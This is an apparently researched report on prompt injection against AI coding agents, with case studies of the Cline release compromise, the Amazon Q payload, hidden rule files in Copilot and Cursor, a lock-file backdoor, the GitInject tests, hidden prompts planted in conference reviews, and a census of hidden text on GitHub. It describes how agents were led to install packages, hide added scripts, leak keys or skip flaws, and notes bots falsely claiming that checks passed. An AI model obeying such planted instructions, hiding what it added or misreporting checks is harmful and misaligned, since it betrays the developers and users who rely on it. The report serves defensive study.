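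None of these changes would have stopped the July payload, which bypassed the assistant's confirmations from outside. They protect a developer who opens a stranger's file with Amazon Q running. Customers learned of the changes late because the bulletin came more than two months after the last fix. Rehberger also notes that AWS did not list the command flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue.

In 2026, Wiz found a similar problem in the extension, which automatically ran commands written in a project's configuration files without the user's consent. According to SC Media, an attacker could have used this to steal a developer's cloud credentials by getting the developer to open a malicious repository, for instance in a fake coding test for a job. Wiz told AWS on 20 April, and AWS released a patch on 12 May.

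## How did the title of a GitHub issue lead to an unauthorised Cline release?

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, an intruder published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline is an open-source AI coding agent, and npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages. The intruder had added a single install step that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users had not asked for.

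The intruder's most likely way in was an AI agent that read the titles of bug reports.

### An agent that answered every new issue

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a triage agent to the project's GitHub repository. The agent was meant to give each issue a first response and save the maintainers work (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). It ran in GitHub Actions, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month.

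The workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's instructions. It also allowed Claude to run commands on the build machine, edit files and browse the web. A stranger could therefore write a title that read like part of the instructions, and Claude might follow it.

Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository. His title claimed that Claude had to install a helper tool before it could continue, and Claude installed it in every test. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation. Claude saw only the install command, so it could not inspect the script beforehand. The command also seemed to fetch the package from Cline's own repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes changes saved in a personal copy of a project available through the original project's address too.

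This access was of little use by itself. The workflow could read the code and write on issues but not change the code, and the only secret it could access directly was Cline's key for using Claude.

### How triage could reach the release tokens

The triage agent shared a cache with Cline's other workflows. A cache stores files, such as downloaded components, so that automated jobs can reuse them. On GitHub, every workflow on a project's main branch can write to the same cache. A program running in the triage job could therefore replace the genuine files with altered ones. Khan notes that a GitHub change in November 2025 cut the time this takes to minutes.

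Every night, another workflow used components from the cache to build and publish a test version of Cline. Any altered file in the cache would therefore run inside a job that held three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. The last two are stores that distribute Cline's editor extension.

Cline had protected its production releases better than its nightly ones. Production releases did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve them. But the nightly tokens could also publish production versions, because the extension stores issue tokens per publisher, not per extension, and Cline used the same npm package name for both kinds of release. An attacker with a nightly token could therefore publish a production release without a maintainer's approval.

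### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to one of Cline's developers a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

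Somebody else had already tried the attack. Michael Bargury searched the public log of GitHub activity and found issue 8904, since deleted. According to Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account called glthub-actions, which imitates "github-actions" with a lower-case L in place of the first i, opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. Like Khan's, its title mentioned a performance problem and then gave an instruction for the agent to install a helper package. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

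Khan was also watching Cline's public build records and saw odd failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. They resembled the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks through the cache. He reported this in his 9 February post and warned users to turn off automatic updates until Cline confirmed its releases were safe.

### The wrong token

Cline began replacing its credentials on the day Khan published. It successfully replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token. Cline then checked its organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

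On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. He forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked all previously issued tokens and audited every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and had found none that it had not authorised. It said users did not need to do anything.

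The audit showed that nobody had yet used the stolen tokens to publish, but it could not confirm that the tokens had stopped working. After the release on 17 February, Cline wrote to Khan again and admitted that it should have investigated his warning more carefully.

According to Snyk's timeline, Cline replaced credentials a second time on 11 February. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, by grith, says Cline discovered its mistake that day, but Cline's own messages, which Khan reproduces, show that it still believed it had revoked everything. It corrected itself six days later.

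### Eight hours on npm

The main program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the previous release. According to Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. The intruder's version had been available for about eight hours.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline with a cryptographic record linking each package to its source code, whereas a user account had published this one without such a record. Anyone who checked could see the difference, but npm accepted the package.

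Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is close to normal traffic for the package. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the preceding month, an average of roughly 4,600 every eight hours. People and automated systems were already installing Cline, so the intruder did not need to trick anyone into visiting a page or opening a file.

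Nobody has published a count of compromised machines. The title of grith's post treats the 4,000 downloads as 4,000 compromised machines, but a build system may download the same package many times, and a security scanner may download it without installing it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This confirms that the added step worked on at least some computers, unlike the payload in Amazon Q, which never worked.

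### Was it a low-severity incident?

Cline called the payload benign and rated its advisory "low". OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found no evidence that users' data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, agreed with the rating. He thought the attack had "more the character of a prank" and noted that the added step did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith took a more serious view because OpenClaw, once running, can execute commands and read the user's files and credentials, and its service survives a restart. He also cited a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the added step installed the latest version, which probably no longer had that flaw. Plate's assessment better fits what the release did, since Likhith described what OpenClaw could do after someone set it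 up.

The companies also gave users different advice. Plate wrote that users did not need to replace their passwords and tokens, while Snyk told them to replace any that were accessible on an affected machine. Snyk's advice takes more effort but makes sense for a build machine that holds valuable credentials, since it does not depend on the payload having been harmless.

Bargury objected to Cline's low severity rating. In his first post on the case, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, he wrote that the rating and the phrase "unauthorized" publication had made him suspicious. He later called the breach as severe as it gets, because he was judging the intruder's access rather than the package that Cline had rated. The added step could have run any other command, and the intruder may for a time also have held tokens for the editor extension, which had passed five million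 installs. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

The "low" rating reasonably describes what reached users, but it is misleading about how badly Cline's release process had failed, much like the medium score for Amazon Q. This was a real attack with a documented effect on other people's computers, although that effect was mostly an unwanted program they had to remove.

### Who took the token, and when?

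According to both Cline's account and the public records, an outsider published version 2.3.0 with an npm token that Cline had failed to revoke. Cline treats the triage workflow as the cause, but neither Cline nor the researchers have published a log showing the token leaving the build machine. Khan wrote before the release that the triage agent was the most obvious way in, but that he could not be sure it was the one used.

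The date of the theft is also uncertain. Bargury's summary says that the attacker compromised the credentials at 10:51 p.m. Eastern time on 27 January, but that is when the first malicious issue appeared. If the attacker went through the cache, the theft had to wait for a nightly release. Khan says these ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, so the first one after the issue would have been on 29 January. The further test issues and the failures that began on 31 January suggest that the theft may have taken longer.

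Bargury thinks the attacker got the idea from Khan, who had tested the attack on 2 January by filing issues in a public copy of Cline's repository. Khan told Bargury that the copy had stayed public "until recently". The attacker's title used the same invented name for the helper package as some of Khan's tests, so independent discovery is unlikely. Khan's blog post cannot have been the source because it came out 12 days after the attack.

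Khan has denied owning the glthub-actions account, and in an update to his post he stressed that he had tested only on a copy. Bargury, who investigated with an AI tool called Raptor, first had to work out who owned which accounts. Two that had made early copies of Cline's code turned out to be Khan's.

Nobody has publicly identified the person behind glthub-actions. Bargury believes it was a bug bounty hunter, who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. A day before the attack on Cline, the account tried a different trick on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such researchers. The harmless payload also suggests a demonstration. But Cline had not invited anyone to attack its live project, and the account's owner could have reported the flaw without publishing anything. A report in The Hacker News, published after Bargury's first findings, still described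 the intruder's identity and aims as unclear.

The link between glthub-actions and the February release is also an inference. Khan presumes that whoever published the package had exploited the same weakness. The email of 10 February fits that, but its sender was anonymous. The publisher could instead have obtained the token from the person behind glthub-actions.

In its June 2026 post on build pipelines, Microsoft described a similarly unclear case. Someone filed malicious issues in a copy of a large documentation project whose triage workflow had very broad permissions. Microsoft believed the person was testing which payloads worked before either reporting the weakness or exploiting it.

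### A payload in plain sight

The attack on Cline did not need hidden text. The title of issue 8904 was visible in the project's public list, and a maintainer who read it would have wondered why a performance report contained installation instructions. But the agent, Claude, started when the issue arrived, so a maintainer could at best have read the title at the same time. After five minutes, the entry in the list read "user error".

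On 21 December, Cline's maintainers configured the workflow to let strangers start an agent that could run commands. The attacker used this permission five weeks later, without needing the maintainers to do anything more. The attack on GitLab Duo had required the victim to ask a question.

The later steps did not require a person either. The nightly release ran on a timer, and npm accepted version 2.3.0 because the token was valid. Requiring a second person to confirm each publication would have stopped the intruder, even with a working token. But that rule would have been awkward for a project that publishes a test version every night, which may be why such projects prefer tokens.

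Khan's report was the only check that relied on someone at Cline reading it, and it was available for almost four weeks before the attack. If the maintainers had turned off the triage agent during that time, issue 8904 would have had no effect. They removed the agent's workflow on 9 February, but that did not revoke the token that someone had already copied.

At Cline, the attacker misused the project's AI agent to alter a release, whereas the Amazon Q intruder altered a release to misuse the customers' AI assistant. Snyk describes an attack similar to the Amazon Q one in August 2025, when malicious versions of the Nx development tool started Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q with their safety prompts turned off.

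### What Cline changed

Cline removed the triage agent and a similar one for pull requests, and stopped using the cache in workflows that hold release tokens. It told Khan that its slow response to his report was unacceptable and that it was designing a safer way to run such agents, with stricter limits on what they can reach. According to grith's summary of the post-mortem, Cline also added a requirement to verify that it has replaced credentials, started work on deadlines for answering security reports, and commissioned outside audits of its build pipeline.

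npm publishing now uses a method called trusted publishing. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) had recommended it four months before the attack. A pipeline receives a temporary credential for a single job, so there is no long-lived token for anyone to steal or forget to revoke.

Accounts differ on whether Cline used trusted publishing before the attack. grith says it did not, while Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases used it. That "all" is hard to reconcile with Khan's finding that the nightly workflow held an npm token. Plate more plausibly concludes from the packages' metadata that Cline had turned on trusted publishing but had not turned off the old kind of token. Trusted publishing would have helped only if npm also refused tokens, so grith is too confident in saying that it alone would have prevented the attack.

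Even then, a program that gets into the release job could use the temporary credential while the job runs, and the package would carry a genuine record of its origin. Removing the cache from release workflows closes the route Khan described. He had also advised Cline to publish nightly versions under a separate name, with tokens that work only for that name, but this is not among the changes grith lists.

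Users can protect themselves by waiting to install new releases. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects npm packages less than two days old, and a team with such a rule would have skipped version 2.3.0 even without knowing about the attack.

### Warnings before and after

Seventeen days before Cline added its triage agent, the security company Aikido published a description of the same mistake. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, showed that workflows using Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference could pass a stranger's text to an agent that had access to secrets or powerful tools. Aikido found the pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies, though this did not mean they had been attacked. Google's repository for Gemini CLI was also vulnerable, and Google fixed it within four days of the report.

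CyberScoop reported that Daelman called this one of the first verified cases of prompt injection compromising GitHub workflows. Khan later wrote that Aikido had publicly described the exact misconfiguration in Cline's workflow.

In April 2026, two months after the Cline release, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method he called Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* says Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University confirmed that it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. As with Cline, the instructions arrived in text that outsiders can write, such as titles and comments.

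According to Guan's account, as reposted by ThreatCluster, Google's agent posted its own Gemini key in a public issue. Google paid a reward of $1,337. GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended. Besides relying on the model's own resistance, GitHub removed secrets from the agent's environment, scanned its output for credentials and restricted its network access, but Guan got past all three measures. These were demonstrations, like Aikido's.

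### Testing the attacks on real workflows

The Cline case involved one badly configured agent, but *GitInject*, a paper by researchers mostly at Virginia Tech, tested five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. For each test, the researchers' software created a temporary GitHub repository, planted the payload in a pull request or issue, let GitHub run the real workflow, checked what had changed, and then deleted everything.

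When the researchers ran comparable attacks in AgentDojo, a well-known simulated test, it missed 10 of the 14 that worked on real GitHub workflows, and two other simulators missed all 14. The simulated machines did not contain the credentials that GitHub's tools leave on a real one. Testing on real workflows also ruled out false alarms. Claude had suggested an attack that would move a release label to malicious code. It worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the workflow when the attack came from an outsider's account.

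The study tested eleven named attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 of those combinations succeeded with at least one model.

| Where the researchers planted the payload | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's instruction file, added in a pull request | 7 | 7 |
| Pull request description, to steal credentials or sway the review | 6 | 3 |
| Pull request description, to run up the owner's AI bill | 4 | 4 |
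| Issue text | 6 | 1 |

The instruction files worked best because agents give them more authority than ordinary text. Projects use files such as CLAUDE.md to tell agents about their conventions. If a stranger's pull request adds such a file, the reviewing agent may load it as if the project's owner had written it. In one test, the file stated that a separate team reviewed security code, and Claude overlooked a planted weakness that it had reported without the file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted these files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, did not.

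All eight failed attacks used ordinary pull request or issue text. Claude resisted attempts to steal a token or sway its review through a pull request description, and Gemini did not reveal its key that way. Attempts to get an access token through an issue failed against Claude, Gemini and Cline's own agent. Claude and Gemini refused to list the owner's private repositories, but Cline's agent, running on the small model GPT-4o mini, listed them.

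This seems to conflict with Khan's tests, in which Claude followed the planted title every time. *GitInject* even used Anthropic's published example of a triage workflow unchanged, and like Cline's workflow, it let any GitHub user start an agent with unrestricted tools. The results probably differed because the requests did. The issue in *GitInject* asked the agent to post a token, under the pretext of a security audit, whereas Khan's title asked for a routine installation. A model trained to protect secrets has much more reason to refuse the first request than the second. The models also differed, since *GitInject* did not include Claude Opus 4.5.

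The researchers ran each test five times and got the same result every time on GitHub, but they calculated that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. An owner who relied on these results to leave a triage agent open to everyone would be taking a considerable risk.

They also measured defences against the nine attacks that used pull requests. Configuring GitHub's checkout tool not to leave its token on the machine stopped three of them without reducing usefulness. When they also limited the agent's tools and removed Markdown files, the format of the instruction files, two attacks still worked. One of these needed no tools or credentials because it persuaded the agent to overlook the flaw. Refusing to review pull requests from unknown authors stopped all nine, but it also denied automatic review to the newcomers an open-source project may most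 want to attract.

A maintainer could instead approve each run before the agent starts. The researchers did not score this option because the workflows they studied are meant to run unattended. They note that withholding approval blocks every attack in the study, but that an approved run leaves the agent as exposed as before.

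## Have people signed off AI-written work that carried planted content?

Nobody had to approve the harmful change in the Amazon Q or Cline releases, so neither attack shows whether a human reviewer would have caught it. People have signed off AI-written work that carried harmless planted content. Conference reviewers submitted hundreds of AI-written reviews containing phrases that the organisers had planted, and programmers have sent AI-written code to open-source projects with a planted line still in it. The evidence on harmful planted content comes from small laboratory studies and from demonstrations in which the researchers also played the reviewer.

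### Poisoned rule files

AI code editors use rule files, their version of instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Teams share these files, and developers also copy them from public collections. In March 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how the company Pillar Security had hidden an instruction in a rule file.

The file looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages, but it contained invisible Unicode characters that told the assistant to add a script from an outside site. According to SC Media, the hidden text presented the script as a security measure required by company policy and told the assistant not to mention it. When the researchers asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple HTML page, it included the script without mentioning it in its reply. GitHub Copilot did the same.

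A person had two chances to catch this. The first was when the rule file entered the project, but GitHub's page for reviewing pull requests did not display the invisible characters, so even someone who read every visible word would have approved the file. The second was when the AI generated the page, where the script was visible as a line with an unfamiliar address. Karliner calls the attack "virtually invisible" to developers, but that is true only of the instruction. A programmer could well have noticed the extra line in a short page, though it would have been easier to miss in a large change.

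Once reviewers approve the file and it is in the project, it influences every colleague's assistant, and it often survives when someone copies the project. After one mistaken approval, the file keeps affecting later work, and reviewers have to catch each bad result separately.

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained that position on 8 March after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

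Seven weeks later, GitHub began to display a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, which gives people approving rule files a reason to check for it. In its announcement, GitHub (2025) referred readers to Pillar's research and advised them to open such files in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check that the characters are necessary.

The warning does not help with characters that are visible but misleading, such as a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, made this point in *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), two weeks after the announcement. GitHub told the maintainer the same day that it was working on a fix.

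### A backdoor in a file that few people read

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes a demonstration that ended with a finished pull request. The demonstration used Copilot's coding agent, which writes a change when a maintainer assigns it an issue. The security company created a small web application in its own repository and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions.

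The researchers hid text in the issue. GitHub removes HTML comments before passing an issue to this agent, so they used a different HTML element that people don't see either. The text imitated an earlier conversation in which the user had asked for an extra installation step and the agent had promised to carry it out in secret. Copilot can reach only approved internet addresses, but these included GitHub's own file hosting, where the researchers had put their script. Lists of trusted addresses failed in much the same way in EchoLeak and CamoLeak.

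Copilot's pull request added the two languages. It also changed the project's lock file, an automatically generated list of the exact version and download address of every component. One address now led to an altered copy of a genuine component, which let the researchers run commands on the machine hosting the application. The researchers had asked for translations because adding them plausibly requires a new component, so a reviewer would expect the lock file to change.

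Trail of Bits chose the lock file, reasoning that programmers rarely review changes to such files and check each address even less often. The company gives no figures for this claim and did not test it, though many programmers would agree. It played both the attacker and the maintainer, and ran the compromised application on its own computer. It invited readers to inspect the issue and the pull request and decide whether they would have caught the attack, but reports no results.

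The case therefore shows that Copilot could be led to write such a pull request, but not that an unsuspecting maintainer would accept it. People are also poorly suited to this check because they can get bored. A program could compare each download address with the component's official source.

### Have researchers tested reviewers with harmful code?

A few laboratory studies have given programmers flawed AI-written code. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) includes a test with ten people who had all used assistants such as Copilot. Six had security experience, and the other four were developers who had taken cybersecurity courses. Nine accepted at least one of two malicious suggestions. The tenth, who was generally dissatisfied with such tools, edited the suggestions but left the malicious part in.

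The same study compared the poisoned model with a clean one. Eight participants accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's, so the planted flaws did not deter them from accepting it. But ten people is a small group, and they were working on exercises, not on software they would have to maintain. The researchers also tampered with the model itself instead of planting text for it to read, though this matters little for the reviewer, who sees only the resulting code.

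An earlier survey in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) helps explain the result. Developers said they often used AI coding tools without considering that someone might have poisoned them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates visible failures, which make a project's checks fail, from silent defects, which pass them. It also divides reviewing into steps: checking the surface, evaluating the code against the task, finding the defect, and fixing it. The Trail of Bits backdoor would count as a silent defect. A maintainer who opened the application and saw it in Spanish would have completed the surface check and had no obvious reason to go further.

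### Hidden instructions at a machine learning conference

The largest set of observations from outside an experiment comes from academic peer review. ICML, a major machine learning conference, gave its 2026 reviewers two sets of rules. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their wording. The organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who had strongly preferred Policy B. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how they found out who had broken Policy A in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

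They added hidden text to every submitted PDF, asking any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The method came from Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, who had tried several kinds of marker in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). One was a reference to an invented author, which the model was told to put at the start of the review.

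The organisers found the planted phrases in 795 Policy A reviews submitted by 506 people, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. They checked each one by hand, in case a reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text, and later calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. Many ICML reviewers are "reciprocal reviewers", who review other people's papers in connection with a submission of their own. If a reciprocal reviewer had broken the rule, the organisers rejected the associated paper. They rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reviewers. Their post first attributed the rejections to all 506 reviewers, but they corrected it on 26 March because the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions.

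The 1% figure understates how often people broke their promise. The total includes Policy B reviews, which could not violate the ban, and the method missed everyone whose model ignored the instruction or who rewrote its text. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that the trick was easy to get around and publicly known for almost all of the review period.

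These reviewers had formally signed off AI output, since ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes them responsible for everything in their reviews whichever policy they follow. The planted phrases don't prove that the reviewers hadn't read that output, because the organisers designed the instructions to influence a review subtly. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge", which a reviewer could read carefully and see no reason to delete. ICML's organisers make no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

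This evidence is more relevant to attacks because the phrases are bland. A person who copies a harmless sentence without wondering where it came from could do the same with a misleading one. Some authors have tried to exploit this by hiding prompts in their papers that ask AI systems for favourable reviews, a practice discovered in June 2025. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested such papers on GPT-4o, five times each. The model named weaknesses even though the prompts asked it not to, and it also rated the papers highly without the hidden text, so there was no clear sign that the prompts had worked.

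### Traps for unreviewed code

Open-source maintainers have set similar traps for a different reason. In *slop prs* (2026), the maintainer of a popular plugin for coding agents complains about people who see someone else's issue and tell their agent to fix it and open a pull request, sometimes when three others have already submitted the same thing. If the sender has not read the code, the maintainer is the first person to review it.

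Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a public list of MCP servers. The list's maintainer had closed more than 2,000 pull requests by hand in a year and saw the volume rise from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. On a Discord user's joking suggestion, the maintainer added a note to the contribution guide promising automated agents faster acceptance if they ended the title with three robot emojis.

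In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer estimated that another eight came from bots that had not followed the note, which would bring the bots' share to about 70%. At least one bot had registered an account and set up a working build to pass the project's checks, while others falsely claimed that the checks had passed.

Unlike ICML's instructions, the note was visible to people as well as agents. It identified agents well but gave little information about their owners. Some owners may never have looked at the title, while others may have seen the emojis and left them in to get the promised advantage.

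Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, set a trap that is easier to interpret. This report's only source for its wording is *YouTube Summaries*, a machine-written digest of a video about the case, so the details are less certain than Glama's. Ghostty's instruction file told agents never to open issues or pull requests. If a user asked for one anyway, the agent was to add a sentence to the code change calling the user a "sad, dumb little AI driver" without real skills.

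The sentence appeared in a pull request to Docusaurus, Facebook's tool for building documentation sites. Anyone who read the change before submitting it would surely have removed the line, so its presence is strong evidence that nobody did. Hashimoto said that such plants, which he also puts in code comments, catch people "all the time", but he gave no count.

It is not clear how an instruction from Ghostty reached a different project. Someone may have copied Ghostty's instruction file, since developers often reuse such files. If so, the harmless insult spread by the route Pillar had warned about, through someone who had read neither the file nor the result.

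Traps like these are unusual. Nakibly and Babo found a hidden version of the same robot-emoji request in another project, but only about 4% of the hidden text that projects used to manage outsiders' agents was a trap. Projects more often asked agents openly to identify themselves. One project uses a template to ask any agent that fills it in to name its tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined.

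### What a trap can measure

A trap produces a positive result only if the model follows the planted instruction and the marker is still there when the work is submitted. It therefore misses agents that ignore the instruction, as an estimated eight did in Glama's case, and people who delete the marker. The people who delete it include conscientious users, whom the trap is meant to let through, but also people who know about the trap and check only for the marker.

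The positive cases also differ in what they show. An insult in the code shows that the sender did not read the change, but an emoji in a title shows that an agent probably wrote the title, and a pair of bland phrases in a review shows that a model wrote at least part of it. Only the insult is good evidence about human attention, and it comes from a single documented pull request.

A trap may also overstate how often an attacker's instruction would succeed, because a model is more likely to add a silly sentence than to install something suspicious. But it may understate how often people would approve the result. Hashimoto's insult was meant to be noticed, so someone who would have deleted it could still have merged the backdoor in the lock file, which was meant to be overlooked.

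The traps don't show how often reviewers in general sign off AI-written work that carries planted content. They caught strangers sending unsolicited work and academics who had promised to do a task without AI. Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, have more reason to be careful because they have to deal with the consequences, and these cases don't measure how carefully they read.

### Is it fair to set them?

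When NeurIPS hid instructions in papers in 2026, many reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argued that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thought the trap might filter out some bad reviews but would not solve peer review's larger problems.

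The trap also misled people who had not broken the rules. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had planted the text and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag only after he found hidden text in a second paper and read about it on Reddit. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but Auer worries that others may have rejected papers without asking.

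His mistake was reasonable, because authors had put hidden prompts in papers the year before. When organisers use the same technique, it is harder for reviewers to treat hidden text as a sign of cheating. ICML's penalty also punished authors who had reviewed nothing, because rejecting a paper affects everyone who wrote it.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and co-wrote the paper on the method, told The Transmitter that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of people pasting in AI-written reviews. A stronger defense is that ICML's Policy A reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use a model, so an instruction addressed to one posed no risk to those who kept the agreement. NeurIPS also banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, partly to protect confidentiality.

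Developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, had a similar argument about an instruction file for agents in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025). One concern was that agents might disclose the use of AI without the contributor intending it. A project member, maflcko, replied that contributors who don't want to disclose it but fail to read their own submission have only themselves to blame.

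This reply works well for Hashimoto's trap, because reading the change is enough to avoid embarrassment. It works less well for Glama's, because the note promised faster merging for pull requests with the emojis, but the maintainer gave priority to those without them. An owner who read the note and followed it in good faith ended up further back in the queue.

Maintainers could instead ask whether a contributor used AI. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work, including 1% where they did so after a maintainer asked. This figure is weak evidence about contributors whose AI-assisted work was good, because maintainers would not have flagged it. But voluntary disclosure seems to be of little use for identifying the pull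 requests that maintainers most want to find. Without it, some maintainers rely on intuition, and Vanderose records reasons for closing a request such as "looks AI to me".

### Whose job is the review?

GitHub and Cursor have a reasonable case for making users responsible. Many web pages load scripts from outside sites, and the user knows better than the vendor whether a given page should. Models also make mistakes without an attacker, so someone has to read the code anyway. Projects hold their contributors responsible too. Ghostty's *AI POLICY* provides for a public list of people who submit bad AI-generated work, blocks them from contributing again, and lets other projects use the list.

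According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot Chat in VS Code and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model, but he could still reliably trick it. He concluded that users would have to keep monitoring the model's actions carefully for now.

In another case, the vendor relied on an even earlier decision by the user. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports an attack on Copilot Chat through the names of files in a project. The vendor declined to fix it because it considered Workspace Trust sufficient protection. This VS Code setting lets users give standing permission by declaring that they trust a folder's authors. The attack still required the victim to approve some actions inadvertently, but Tenable notes that an attacker could reduce the number of approvals by adding more files.

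Making users responsible assigns blame when a payload gets through, but it doesn't make them able to catch one. In the rule file case, the reviewer could not see the instruction, and GitHub eventually improved the display. In the lock file case, the reviewer could see the change but would have had to check a long list of addresses, which an automatic check does better. In the Docusaurus pull request, the line was visible but the sender had not looked, so a better display would not have helped.

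In both the Pillar and the Trail of Bits demonstrations, the planted text also included an instruction not to mention what the assistant had added. Many people use the assistant's summary to decide where to look in a large change. They would have started with the HTML advice or the new translations and might never have reached the malicious line, so the attacker partly controls a review that starts from the summary. A list of changed files and newly contacted addresses, compiled by ordinary software, would give reviewers a starting point that planted instructions could not rewrite.

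## How common are hidden instructions on GitHub, and do they work?

Researchers staged most of the disclosed cases, so those cases are a poor guide to how often strangers plant instructions. In a census from November 2026, Nakibly and Babo, who work at the security company Radware, searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 instances, of which 43 were attacks.

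### From 142.7 million items to 2,281

About 95.1 million of the items form a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened on GitHub from June to September 2026. The other 47.6 million come from GH Archive, the public log that Bargury used to reconstruct the Amazon Q attack. The log extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments, but it has become incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the complete collection.

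Nakibly and Babo first searched one month of items for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, and others were security reports that quoted an attack to warn people about it. The researchers therefore searched for hidden text instead, collecting whatever people had put in HTML comments.

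After software removed the routine markers that GitHub apps leave behind, about 4.9 million items, or 3.4% of the total, still had hidden text. Most of that text was notes to people. A small, fast OpenAI model, told to flag an item when unsure, picked out 34,448 items that might address an AI agent. A stronger model rechecked those and kept 13,141.

Most of the 13,141 findings were attributed to the wrong author. Many projects put hidden guidance in their forms for new issues and pull requests. GitHub copies the whole form into each new item, so a contributor who fills it in appears to have written the project's hidden text. Nakibly and Babo compared the findings with every version of the projects' forms since August 2025 and discarded 7,890, or 60%.

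They read the remaining 5,251 by hand, each in the context of the full item and its project. They removed 1,901 that were false positives or owners' tests of their own agents, 1,028 markers for which they found no AI reader, and 41 that were declared security tests or payloads aimed at ordinary scripts.

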